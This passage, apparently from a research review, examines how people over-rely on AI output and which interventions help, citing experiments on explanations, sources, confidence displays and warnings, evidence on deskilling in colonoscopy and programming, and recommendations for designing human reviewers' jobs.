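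Physicians who mentioned scepticism or a lack of transparency were less likely to use the AI result. Those who used it tended to work in clinics that already relied more on digital technology, but they did not prescribe noticeably better or worse than those who did not use it.

Some of this caution would be sensible in practice. The tool was hypothetical, and a doctor who has used dipsticks for twenty years has reason to doubt a new product's advertised accuracy. The physicians responded more strongly when the researchers stated a higher accuracy, so they weren't ignoring the figures. But if a real tool were as accurate as described, continuing to discount it would waste much of its value.

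### When the AI alone scored higher

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

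Most of the physicians probably never saw answers that would score 92%, so this doesn't show that they rejected them. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone. Many physicians used it like a search engine, asking short questions without giving the full case, and they often dismissed valid suggestions, according to *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*. The scoring also rewarded written explanations as well as the right diagnosis, and a doctor who is sure of the answer may not write down the reasons.

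Training may also matter, since the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial described earlier gained far more from a language model.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. Infosys BPM's *a blueprint for designing a human-AI collaboration model* gives the example of spotting fraudulent reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and people with AI were right 69% of the time. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test, because a person can improve a lot with AI and still do worse than AI alone.

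The results behind the average also vary by type of work. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* concludes from the meta-analysis that collaboration suits creative tasks better than decisions. Most review is closer to a decision, since the reviewer has to accept or reject something. All the experiments predate current models.

A later AI system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, had a much larger lead over physicians. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

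The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and colleagues. They also considered the 21 generalists, who scored 20%, too few to support broad conclusions.

Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already gathered and written down the facts about the patient. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a doctor in the room can notice that someone looks sicker than their test results suggest. Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician, because their cases did not test interviewing patients or collecting data.

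Comparing physicians with an AI also doesn't show whether their review would make its diagnoses more accurate. If the AI is right 85% of the time, review raises accuracy only when the share of wrong diagnoses that physicians correct is more than about 5.7 times the share of right diagnoses that they overturn.

### Reasons to keep a less accurate reviewer

Accuracy weights every error equally, so it can obscure rare but severe ones. Suppose an AI gets 99 of 100 contracts right, and the wrong one would cost $20,000. A reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it but also introduces a $500 mistake into each of 5 correct contracts. Average accuracy falls from 99% to 94.5%. But the reviewer prevents an average loss of $10,000 and causes $2,500 of damage, so after paying $10 per contract for review, the firm is $6,500 better off on average.

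This argument works only if the reviewer catches the severe errors. People can miss an error even when it is severe. In the test of coding agents, an automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. An employer who keeps reviewers for this reason should separately measure how often they catch severe errors.

People and AI may also make different errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula combining each radiologist's reading with the AI's estimate would beat 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. The human readings therefore added useful information, even though most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI. But the radiologists did not achieve this gain when they tried to combine the information themselves.

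The fact-checking results suggest that people can add value by deciding only the cases where the AI is unsure, without having to combine their judgment with the AI's. This supports human review of some cases rather than all of them, but it depends on knowing when the AI is unsure. The researchers could check how often the AI was right at each level of confidence because they had almost 42,000 statements with known answers. Few offices have anything like that for their letters or contracts.

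Another argument for human review is that a person must answer for the decision. Kottler, a radiologist, told Radiology Today that patients do not want AI systems to handle their care on their own. Even a perfectly accurate AI can't explain its decision to a grieving family or lose its licence. Fear of blame doesn't seem to have driven the Danish physicians' caution, since none of them mentioned liability when explaining how they used the AI result. However, Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible, so physicians elsewhere might answer differently.

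Accountability doesn't necessarily require someone to review every output. A hospital can make a named doctor responsible for an AI system, with the authority to audit or stop it, without having that doctor approve each result. If patients or the law require a person to make every decision, meeting that requirement may justify some loss of accuracy. In the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, having people make every decision would produce 34 more wrong answers per 1,000 statements than using the AI alone.

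## Which interventions reduce over-reliance?

Anything that makes people warier of AI will probably reduce the number of wrong answers they accept, but it may also lead them to reject right ones and spend more time on each answer. Few of the experiments below measured all three effects.

### Answering first, or waiting

A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

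When the AI was wrong, people picked its ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The full task also required choosing the best substitute, and on that measure the rate fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. On the same questions, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with a forcing design and 8% with an ordinary one. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost with the ordinary designs.

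Overall, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing designs (57%) as with ordinary ones (56%). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to choose the 30-second wait, which would add 50 minutes to the review of 100 outputs.

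Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on 400 people using advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing the advice. One group then saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out for themselves. The other two interventions were a highlighting of uncertain words and a reminder to verify. These are the results for the logic questions:

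| What people saw | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 63% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |

The first rate is RAIR. The second is slightly broader than RSR, because it includes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong but gave different answers.

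The group given ordinary advice had also answered before seeing it, but still resisted less than half of the wrong advice. Withholding the final answer raised that share. People also used less of the right advice, but that drop could be due to chance. In the bean task, however, the share of people who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the comparison group did.

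The hypothetical reviewer from the first section started with 70 right answers out of 100. At the rates in the table, that reviewer would finish with about 78 using either ordinary advice or advice without the final answer, 77 with highlighting, and 80 with the reminder. Rejecting more wrong advice does little for accuracy when people also ignore more of the right advice, though it may still be worthwhile if missed errors are very expensive.

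Forcing questions can also direct people's attention to how an AI approached a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a key step, some answered both and some answered neither. The paper concludes that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but they did significantly better only when compared with the what-if questions, not when compared with no questions.

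The odds of judging a draft correctly were 55% lower with the assumption questions than with no questions, after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between participants. Before the adjustment, average accuracy was higher with the assumption questions, so the experiment gives no firm reason to expect them to help. Participants rated both sets of questions together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't clearly improve their judgement.

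### Why can a good explanation make over-reliance worse?

A reader who doesn't know the subject may treat a fluent explanation, or the mere presence of one, as a sign that the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) add in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

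In one experiment, 308 people got hard factual questions with two possible answers. They also saw an AI's answer, which was right half the time and came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 64 seconds |
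| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. Whether this improves people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time, the acceptance rates imply that adding an explanation would raise people's accuracy from about 63% to 72%, even though they would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

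Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers without an equal drop in their acceptance of right ones, but each question took about 20 seconds longer. People opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, and some said that the presence of links made an answer more credible. Acceptance rates for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot could answer alone, so many participants would have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

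People did accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can see at once whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might explain that it gave most weight to age and past arrests. That explanation describes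 how the program reached its prediction but gives a judge no way to check whether the prediction is right.

This would explain why earlier research on explanations had such mixed results. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of whether people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did better in all five tests where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, they appeared to do better, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

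Verification may also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a quotation from a lease can confirm the notice period, but no single quotation can confirm that a summary of the lease is complete.

### Reasons, quotations and highlights

The theory predicts that people will catch more errors when they see evidence from the source than when they see the AI's own reasons. An early fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), supports this, though it had only 16 people per group. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who read retrieved passages instead. When the explanation was right, people who read it did better than those who read passages, at 87% compared with 79%.

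*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) compared three aids for checking details that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those who saw the full article and judged the details about as accurately. People who saw an AI-written explanation also worked quickly but caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so an AI told to look for contradictions might do better.

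Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may still be best for complicated answers. They chose the paragraphs by matching words in the AI's answer, and a wrong answer can match a paragraph that seems to support it but doesn't settle the question, as in the dermatology study.

Access to evidence may also make explanations less harmful. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two pieces of evidence were one click away on the same screen. People mostly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment. However, every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show that access to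 it made the difference.

What a citation links to also matters. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged wrong claims about data to be less accurate when citations led to the steps of the analysis than when the claims came with computer code or nothing. Code contains the same analysis, but few people can check it quickly. Worledge and colleagues chose linked quotations for their court assistant for a similar reason. Layout can also help people check the reasoning itself. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people were better at finding the wrong step in an interactive diagram than in ordinary text. They took 58 seconds per question instead of 65, but that difference could be due to chance.

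Highlighting saves time, but its effect on errors seems to depend on what is highlighted. In *HoT* (2025), an AI highlighted the facts from the question that it had used. People checked its answers almost 25% faster, but the highlights made them more inclined to believe that an answer was right. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which an AI highlighted legal complaints. The highlights cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries of the complaints improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights in an AI's answer may just make it look well supported, without directing people to the evidence as highlights in the original document do.

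### Stated confidence

A confidence display is meant to direct reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong. One of the ordinary designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain, but this made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. People followed wrong advice less often on the logic questions, but they also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the bean task, they were less likely to adopt good advice in full. Word probability is a crude signal of accuracy, because a word in a true statement can have a low probability simply when there are other ways to phrase it, and false statements can consist of high-probability words.

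An inaccurate uncertainty display can lead reviewers to check the wrong outputs. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts contain an error, and a reviewer has time to check only the 20 that the AI marks as least certain. If 8 of the 10 wrong drafts are among those 20, a reviewer who finds every error in the drafts they check catches 80% of the errors. If only 2 are, the reviewer catches 20%, which is no better than checking 20 drafts at random, and the other 8 errors go out in drafts marked as more certain.

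There is less direct evidence on how people react to confident errors. Warren and colleagues varied the AI's certainty separately from whether it was right. Participants found its explanations especially helpful when its certainty was high, which suggests that misplaced certainty could make a bad explanation more persuasive, though how helpful people find an explanation doesn't measure whether they accept it.

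False assurances of safety may do more harm than false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested AI models that inspected computer code with notes from another program. When the notes falsely said that a safety check existed, the models' detection rate for real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them more often than they disputed false assurances. People might behave differently, but they too have more reason to investigate a warning than an assurance of safety.

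### The Lahore trial

A planned trial will test a confidence display on 50 physicians in Pakistan, according to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (NCT07328815). Each physician will assess six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations will contain deliberate errors. Half of the physicians will also see the confidence display, a behavioural nudge that steers their attention without restricting their choices.

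The nudge has two parts. The first shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second is a colour based on how confident three AI models are, on average, in the recommendation. Red means their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that level but below 100%, and green means all three are 100% confident.

In early 2026, the registration still listed the trial as not yet enrolling, and no results appear to have been published. Because one group gets both parts of the nudge and the other gets neither, the trial won't show which part works. It may also overstate how well the colours work, because models may detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than their own, so red could appear more reliably in the trial than in a clinic. The three correct recommendations will help show whether the warning colours also make physicians reject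 good advice, if the researchers report those cases separately.

### Warnings

Bo and colleagues tested three interventions, one of which was a one-sentence reminder to verify, shown under every piece of advice. The reminder took people little extra time, and it was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. However, it did so only for the logic questions, and each participant answered just two of those. Because the experiment tested several interventions on several measures, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

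Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A warning also doesn't help people find the error. Many of the aided students in the life-support experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check.

### Training

Training could teach people which errors an AI tends to make and how to look for them. The physicians in Qazi's trial did much worse with wrong advice despite 20 hours of training, while those in the earlier Pakistani trial gained a great deal from a language model. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have helped when the advice was right, when it was wrong, in both cases or in neither. The Lahore trial won't settle this, because only people with at least ten hours of training can take part.

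Lessons about particular errors may also become outdated when the model changes. Practice with a display, such as one that highlights uncertainty, might stay useful for longer. Bo and colleagues suggest that people could learn to use highlighted uncertainty better, but they did not test this.

### Rewards and accountability

Rewards give people a reason to check AI outputs, but small ones don't seem to be enough. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment did not improve accuracy, and participants in Bo and colleagues' study over-relied on the AI even though they could earn up to 26 cents on top of $1.28. Bo and colleagues offered everyone the bonus, so we can't tell how participants would have behaved without it.

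How an employer pays reviewers also affects over-reliance. Suppose an AI gets 99 of 100 drafts right, and a reviewer earns $1 for each correct decision. The reviewer would earn $99 by approving everything unread and $100 by reviewing perfectly, so paying for accuracy gives them almost no reason to read the drafts. A larger payment for each real error caught would encourage more careful review, but the employer would also need to deduct pay for false alarms, or the reviewer could profit by flagging everything.

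Holding reviewers accountable for missed errors but not for needless rejections gives them good reason to reject anything doubtful. None of the experiments described here varied how accountable people were for accepting generative AI's errors.

### Writing without a single right answer

Researchers can measure how much an AI influenced a piece of writing even when the task has no single right answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write two responses to a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. People's texts became more like the suggestion in vocabulary, structure and sentiment when it was a complete answer, but only the similarity in sentiment rose significantly when it was a list of points. This may favour giving writers a list of points instead of a draft, but the two kinds of suggestion were used for different tasks,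 which could also explain the difference.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as someone writes, how closely the text matches AI output they have pasted in. Four students tried it. One worked to bring the bars down, while another decided they could rely on the AI more. The students said the bars made them more aware of the AI's influence, but the study did not measure whether their writing improved.

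The AI suggestions in the main experiment were accurate, so using them was not over-reliance. A similarity bar also doesn't measure whether a borrowed idea is good. If someone rewords an AI's false claim, the bar may fall even though the error remains.

### How the interventions compare

The table compares each intervention with ordinary AI output unless it gives another comparison.

| Intervention | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
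|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, clicking or waiting | Fewer on one of two measures | Probably slightly fewer | 30 seconds per answer for the wait | Moderate, from a simulated AI in 2021 |
| Withholding the final answer | Fewer | Fewer in one of two tasks | Up to about twice as long on the advice | Moderate |
| Questions about the AI's plan | No clear change | No clear change | No clear rise in workload | Weak, with conflicting analyses |
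| AI-written explanation | More | More | A few seconds | Fairly strong |
| Clickable sources | Fewer | No clear change | About 20 seconds per question | Moderate |
| Source passages, compared with AI-written explanations | Fewer | Possibly fewer | Less than reading the full document | Moderate |
| Highlighted facts in the AI's answer | Probably more | Probably more | About 25% less time | Weak |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Fewer in one of two tasks | Possibly fewer | Some extra time | Mixed |
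| Colour-coded confidence for physicians | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No results yet |
| Reminder to verify | Possibly fewer | No clear change | Almost none | Weak, and may fade |
| Training | Unknown | Possibly more | 10 to 20 hours in the Pakistani trials | Very weak |
| Small bonus for accuracy | No clear change | No clear change | Unknown | Weak, and larger rewards are untested |
| Personal accountability | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Indirect |
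| Display of similarity to AI text | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Very weak, from four students |

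## Does working with AI weaken the skills that review needs?

Most ways of reducing over-reliance make people look harder at an AI's output, which helps only if they can recognise an error. Professionals have usually gained that ability by doing the work themselves. A solicitor who has drafted fifty leases will notice a missing clause that a newcomer would overlook. If AI does the drafting, the people who check it get less of this practice. In the one-task model, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% would cut the net gain from $36.80 to $27.60 per draft.

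Experts who work with AI could lose a skill they already have, which is known as deskilling. Novices could fail to gain the skill. People at any level could also give up sooner on a task once AI help is gone, even if they still know how to do it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of these problems to see and in principle the easiest to fix, because an expert's results get worse and more practice can restore them. A novice's failure to learn is harder to see because there are no earlier results to compare with.

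### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system, which is not generative AI, marks suspicious areas on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

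The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

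If the doctors did become less skilled, this matters even when the AI is on, because only the doctor can find a growth that the AI fails to mark. Romańczyk suspects that they had got used to looking for the box on the screen. He calls this the "Google Maps effect" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*), but the study collected no data on the cause.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience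 could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

The patients differed too. Those in the later group were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients probably differed in other ways, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous.

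A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower afterward, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest decline is still possible.

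Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the AI, they had not come to depend on it, and the trial was a weak test of what happens to people who do rely on AI.

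### What happens when help is withdrawn?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports on three randomised trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, which recruited 1,222 people in total. In each trial, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other practised without it. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone.

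| Trial | People analysed | Correct: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had practised with AI got fewer of the final questions right in all three trials. They also skipped more, but in the second trial that difference could be due to chance, so the evidence for lower persistence is weaker than for lower scores.

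The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The second trial instead used an unaided test at the start, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

How people used the AI may also matter. In the second trial, those who mostly asked it for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use it. Those who said they hadn't used it got 89% right, 12 points more than the comparison group, which had no AI to use, so those who avoided the AI were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

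Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the final questions came immediately afterwards, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts even an hour. Participants lost nothing by skipping a question, whereas most people at work would. The AI's answers were always correct, so the trials measured how well people solve problems alone, not how well they find someone else's mistakes.

### Do novices learn less?

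In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested skills closer to those a reviewer needs. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

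The developers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, roughly 15 percentage points below those without it, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how such errors arise.

Again, results varied with how people used the AI. Four developers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and the developers chose how to use the AI, so the figures suggest ways to learn with AI but don't show that they work. The developers also took the quiz straight after the task, and Anthropic, which supported the research,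 acknowledges that a low score that day may not mean lower skill a year later.

Results from longer courses are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 students learning to program. When the final exam barred AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as the others, scoring 0.06 standard deviations lower (confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher). When the exam allowed AI, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. A school that allows AI in exams could therefore mistake higher scores for more learning.

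In mathematics, the results are worse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' practice work by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the comparison group on an exam without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed as a tutor reduced this harm.

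Employers can't easily tell from AI-assisted work who has learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to support practice and the other to avoid it. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from an online platform with no enforced limits on AI into contests that ban it. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds for those contests admit programmers who used AI to support practice and exclude those who used it to avoid practice.

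### The missing junior loop

If novices learn by doing routine work, a firm that automates this work may later run short of people who can check it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Their model treats experience as a stock that practice builds up and time wears down. With simpler symbols than theirs, the yearly change in experience is

δ × E^γ × (W + σQ)^(1 − γ) − kX

Here X is the current stock of experience, E is time in education, W is time spent on routine work and Q is time spent on simulated practice. σ is the fidelity of the simulation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and δ and k set how fast people learn and how fast experience fades.

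The formula multiplies education by practice, so study builds no experience if W and Q are both zero. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, the flow of new experience halves, because the square root of a quarter is a half. The stock of experience eventually halves too. Simulation can replace the lost work, but if people learn half as much per hour from it, they need two hours of simulation for each lost hour of work.

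Each firm has a reason to let this happen, because it saves a junior's wages now, while the shortage of experts comes years later and partly affects other firms. The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is realistic simulated practice, which AI could make cheaper and better suited to each learner.

In the model, time spent checking AI output adds nothing to experience, but a junior who compares an AI's draft with a senior colleague's corrections may learn a good deal. The customer support workers in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond apparently learned from their AI assistant's suggestions, since they stayed more productive when the assistant was down.

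Employment data give some support to the first half of the loop. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. *Vibe Coding* reports that enrolment at Epicodus, an American coding school, fell by more than 75% in the year to January 2024, though the school did not publicly blame AI. Technology companies were also cutting jobs then for other reasons, which would have put people off learning to code.

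No data yet test whether having fewer juniors today will mean fewer capable reviewers later. *Vibe Coding* puts the delay at five to ten years, and ChatGPT is only four years old. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the data companies collect on AI use make it much easier to see people applying existing skills than gaining new ones. A direct test would follow firms that cut junior hiring and firms that did not, and later have staff at both review work with known errors.

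### When AI help improves learning

AI can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. That trial compared AI with a lesson, whereas the trials by Liu and by Shen and Tamkin compared AI help with doing the work alone. An AI tutor could therefore be better than a lesson even if an AI that supplies answers is worse than practice.

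Doctors may benefit from learning with AI too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those trained without it. But the study used past records from only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to train with or without AI. In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they lost it, their detection rate was no different from their original rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

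Of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% said AI had let them take on work that was previously beyond their reach, and some described learning new skills. Taking on such work is different from being able to check it. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably evaluate its own output, which leaves developers to check kinds of code they have never written.

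The most relevant evidence on review is discouraging but limited. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people verified claims over several weeks. They were more accurate with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items declined just after they used AI. The paper also cites another study that found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after AI help.

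### Which skills does review need?

Some skills can fade without making anyone a worse reviewer. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but they consider reading code, understanding the concepts behind it and debugging it important for overseeing AI's work. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who reviews AI drafts may no longer need to write a contract quickly from scratch, but still has to know what the contract should contain and whether the law has changed.

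Subject knowledge is probably the hardest of these skills to do without. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that violated one of the task's definitions. A careful reader with no training can find swapped digits. As AI makes fewer such slips, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that require a reviewer who understands the work.

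People may not be able to gain these skills without first doing the work. Debugging is central to review, and the developers with AI fell furthest behind in it, apparently because they had fixed fewer errors of their own. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never learns them will struggle with algebra.

A reviewer who must take over when the AI fails also has to keep the skill of doing the work without it. For example, a doctor whose AI system goes down after a cyberattack has to find growths alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks than for physical ones, but that earlier research leaves open how long people keep the ability to verify and how long they take to rebuild it. An employer who relies on people as a backup would need both figures to decide how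 much practice without AI to build into the job.

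## How should a reviewer's job be designed?

Besides planning practice without AI, an employer has to decide which outputs people review and at what stage, who reviews them, what evidence, time and power the reviewers have, and how to tell whether they catch errors. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried the recommendation on AI output and compared it with an alternative. "Inferred" means that the support comes from another field or a related question, and "untested" means that the recommendation rests on argument alone.

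| Decision | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs | Review those most likely to be wrong | Tested, on true-or-false questions |
| Which outputs | Add a random sample of the rest | Inferred from statistical sampling |
| Stage | Check long tasks partway through | Tested in one small study |
| Stage | Check before any step that nobody can undo | Untested |
| Reviewer | Choose people who know the subject | Inferred from comparisons of experts and novices |
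| Reviewer | Choose people who gain nothing by approving | Untested |
| Evidence | Show passages from the source | Tested |
| Time | Set the time per output from measured detection rates | Untested |
| Time | Schedule breaks and rotate tasks | Inferred from research on fatigue |
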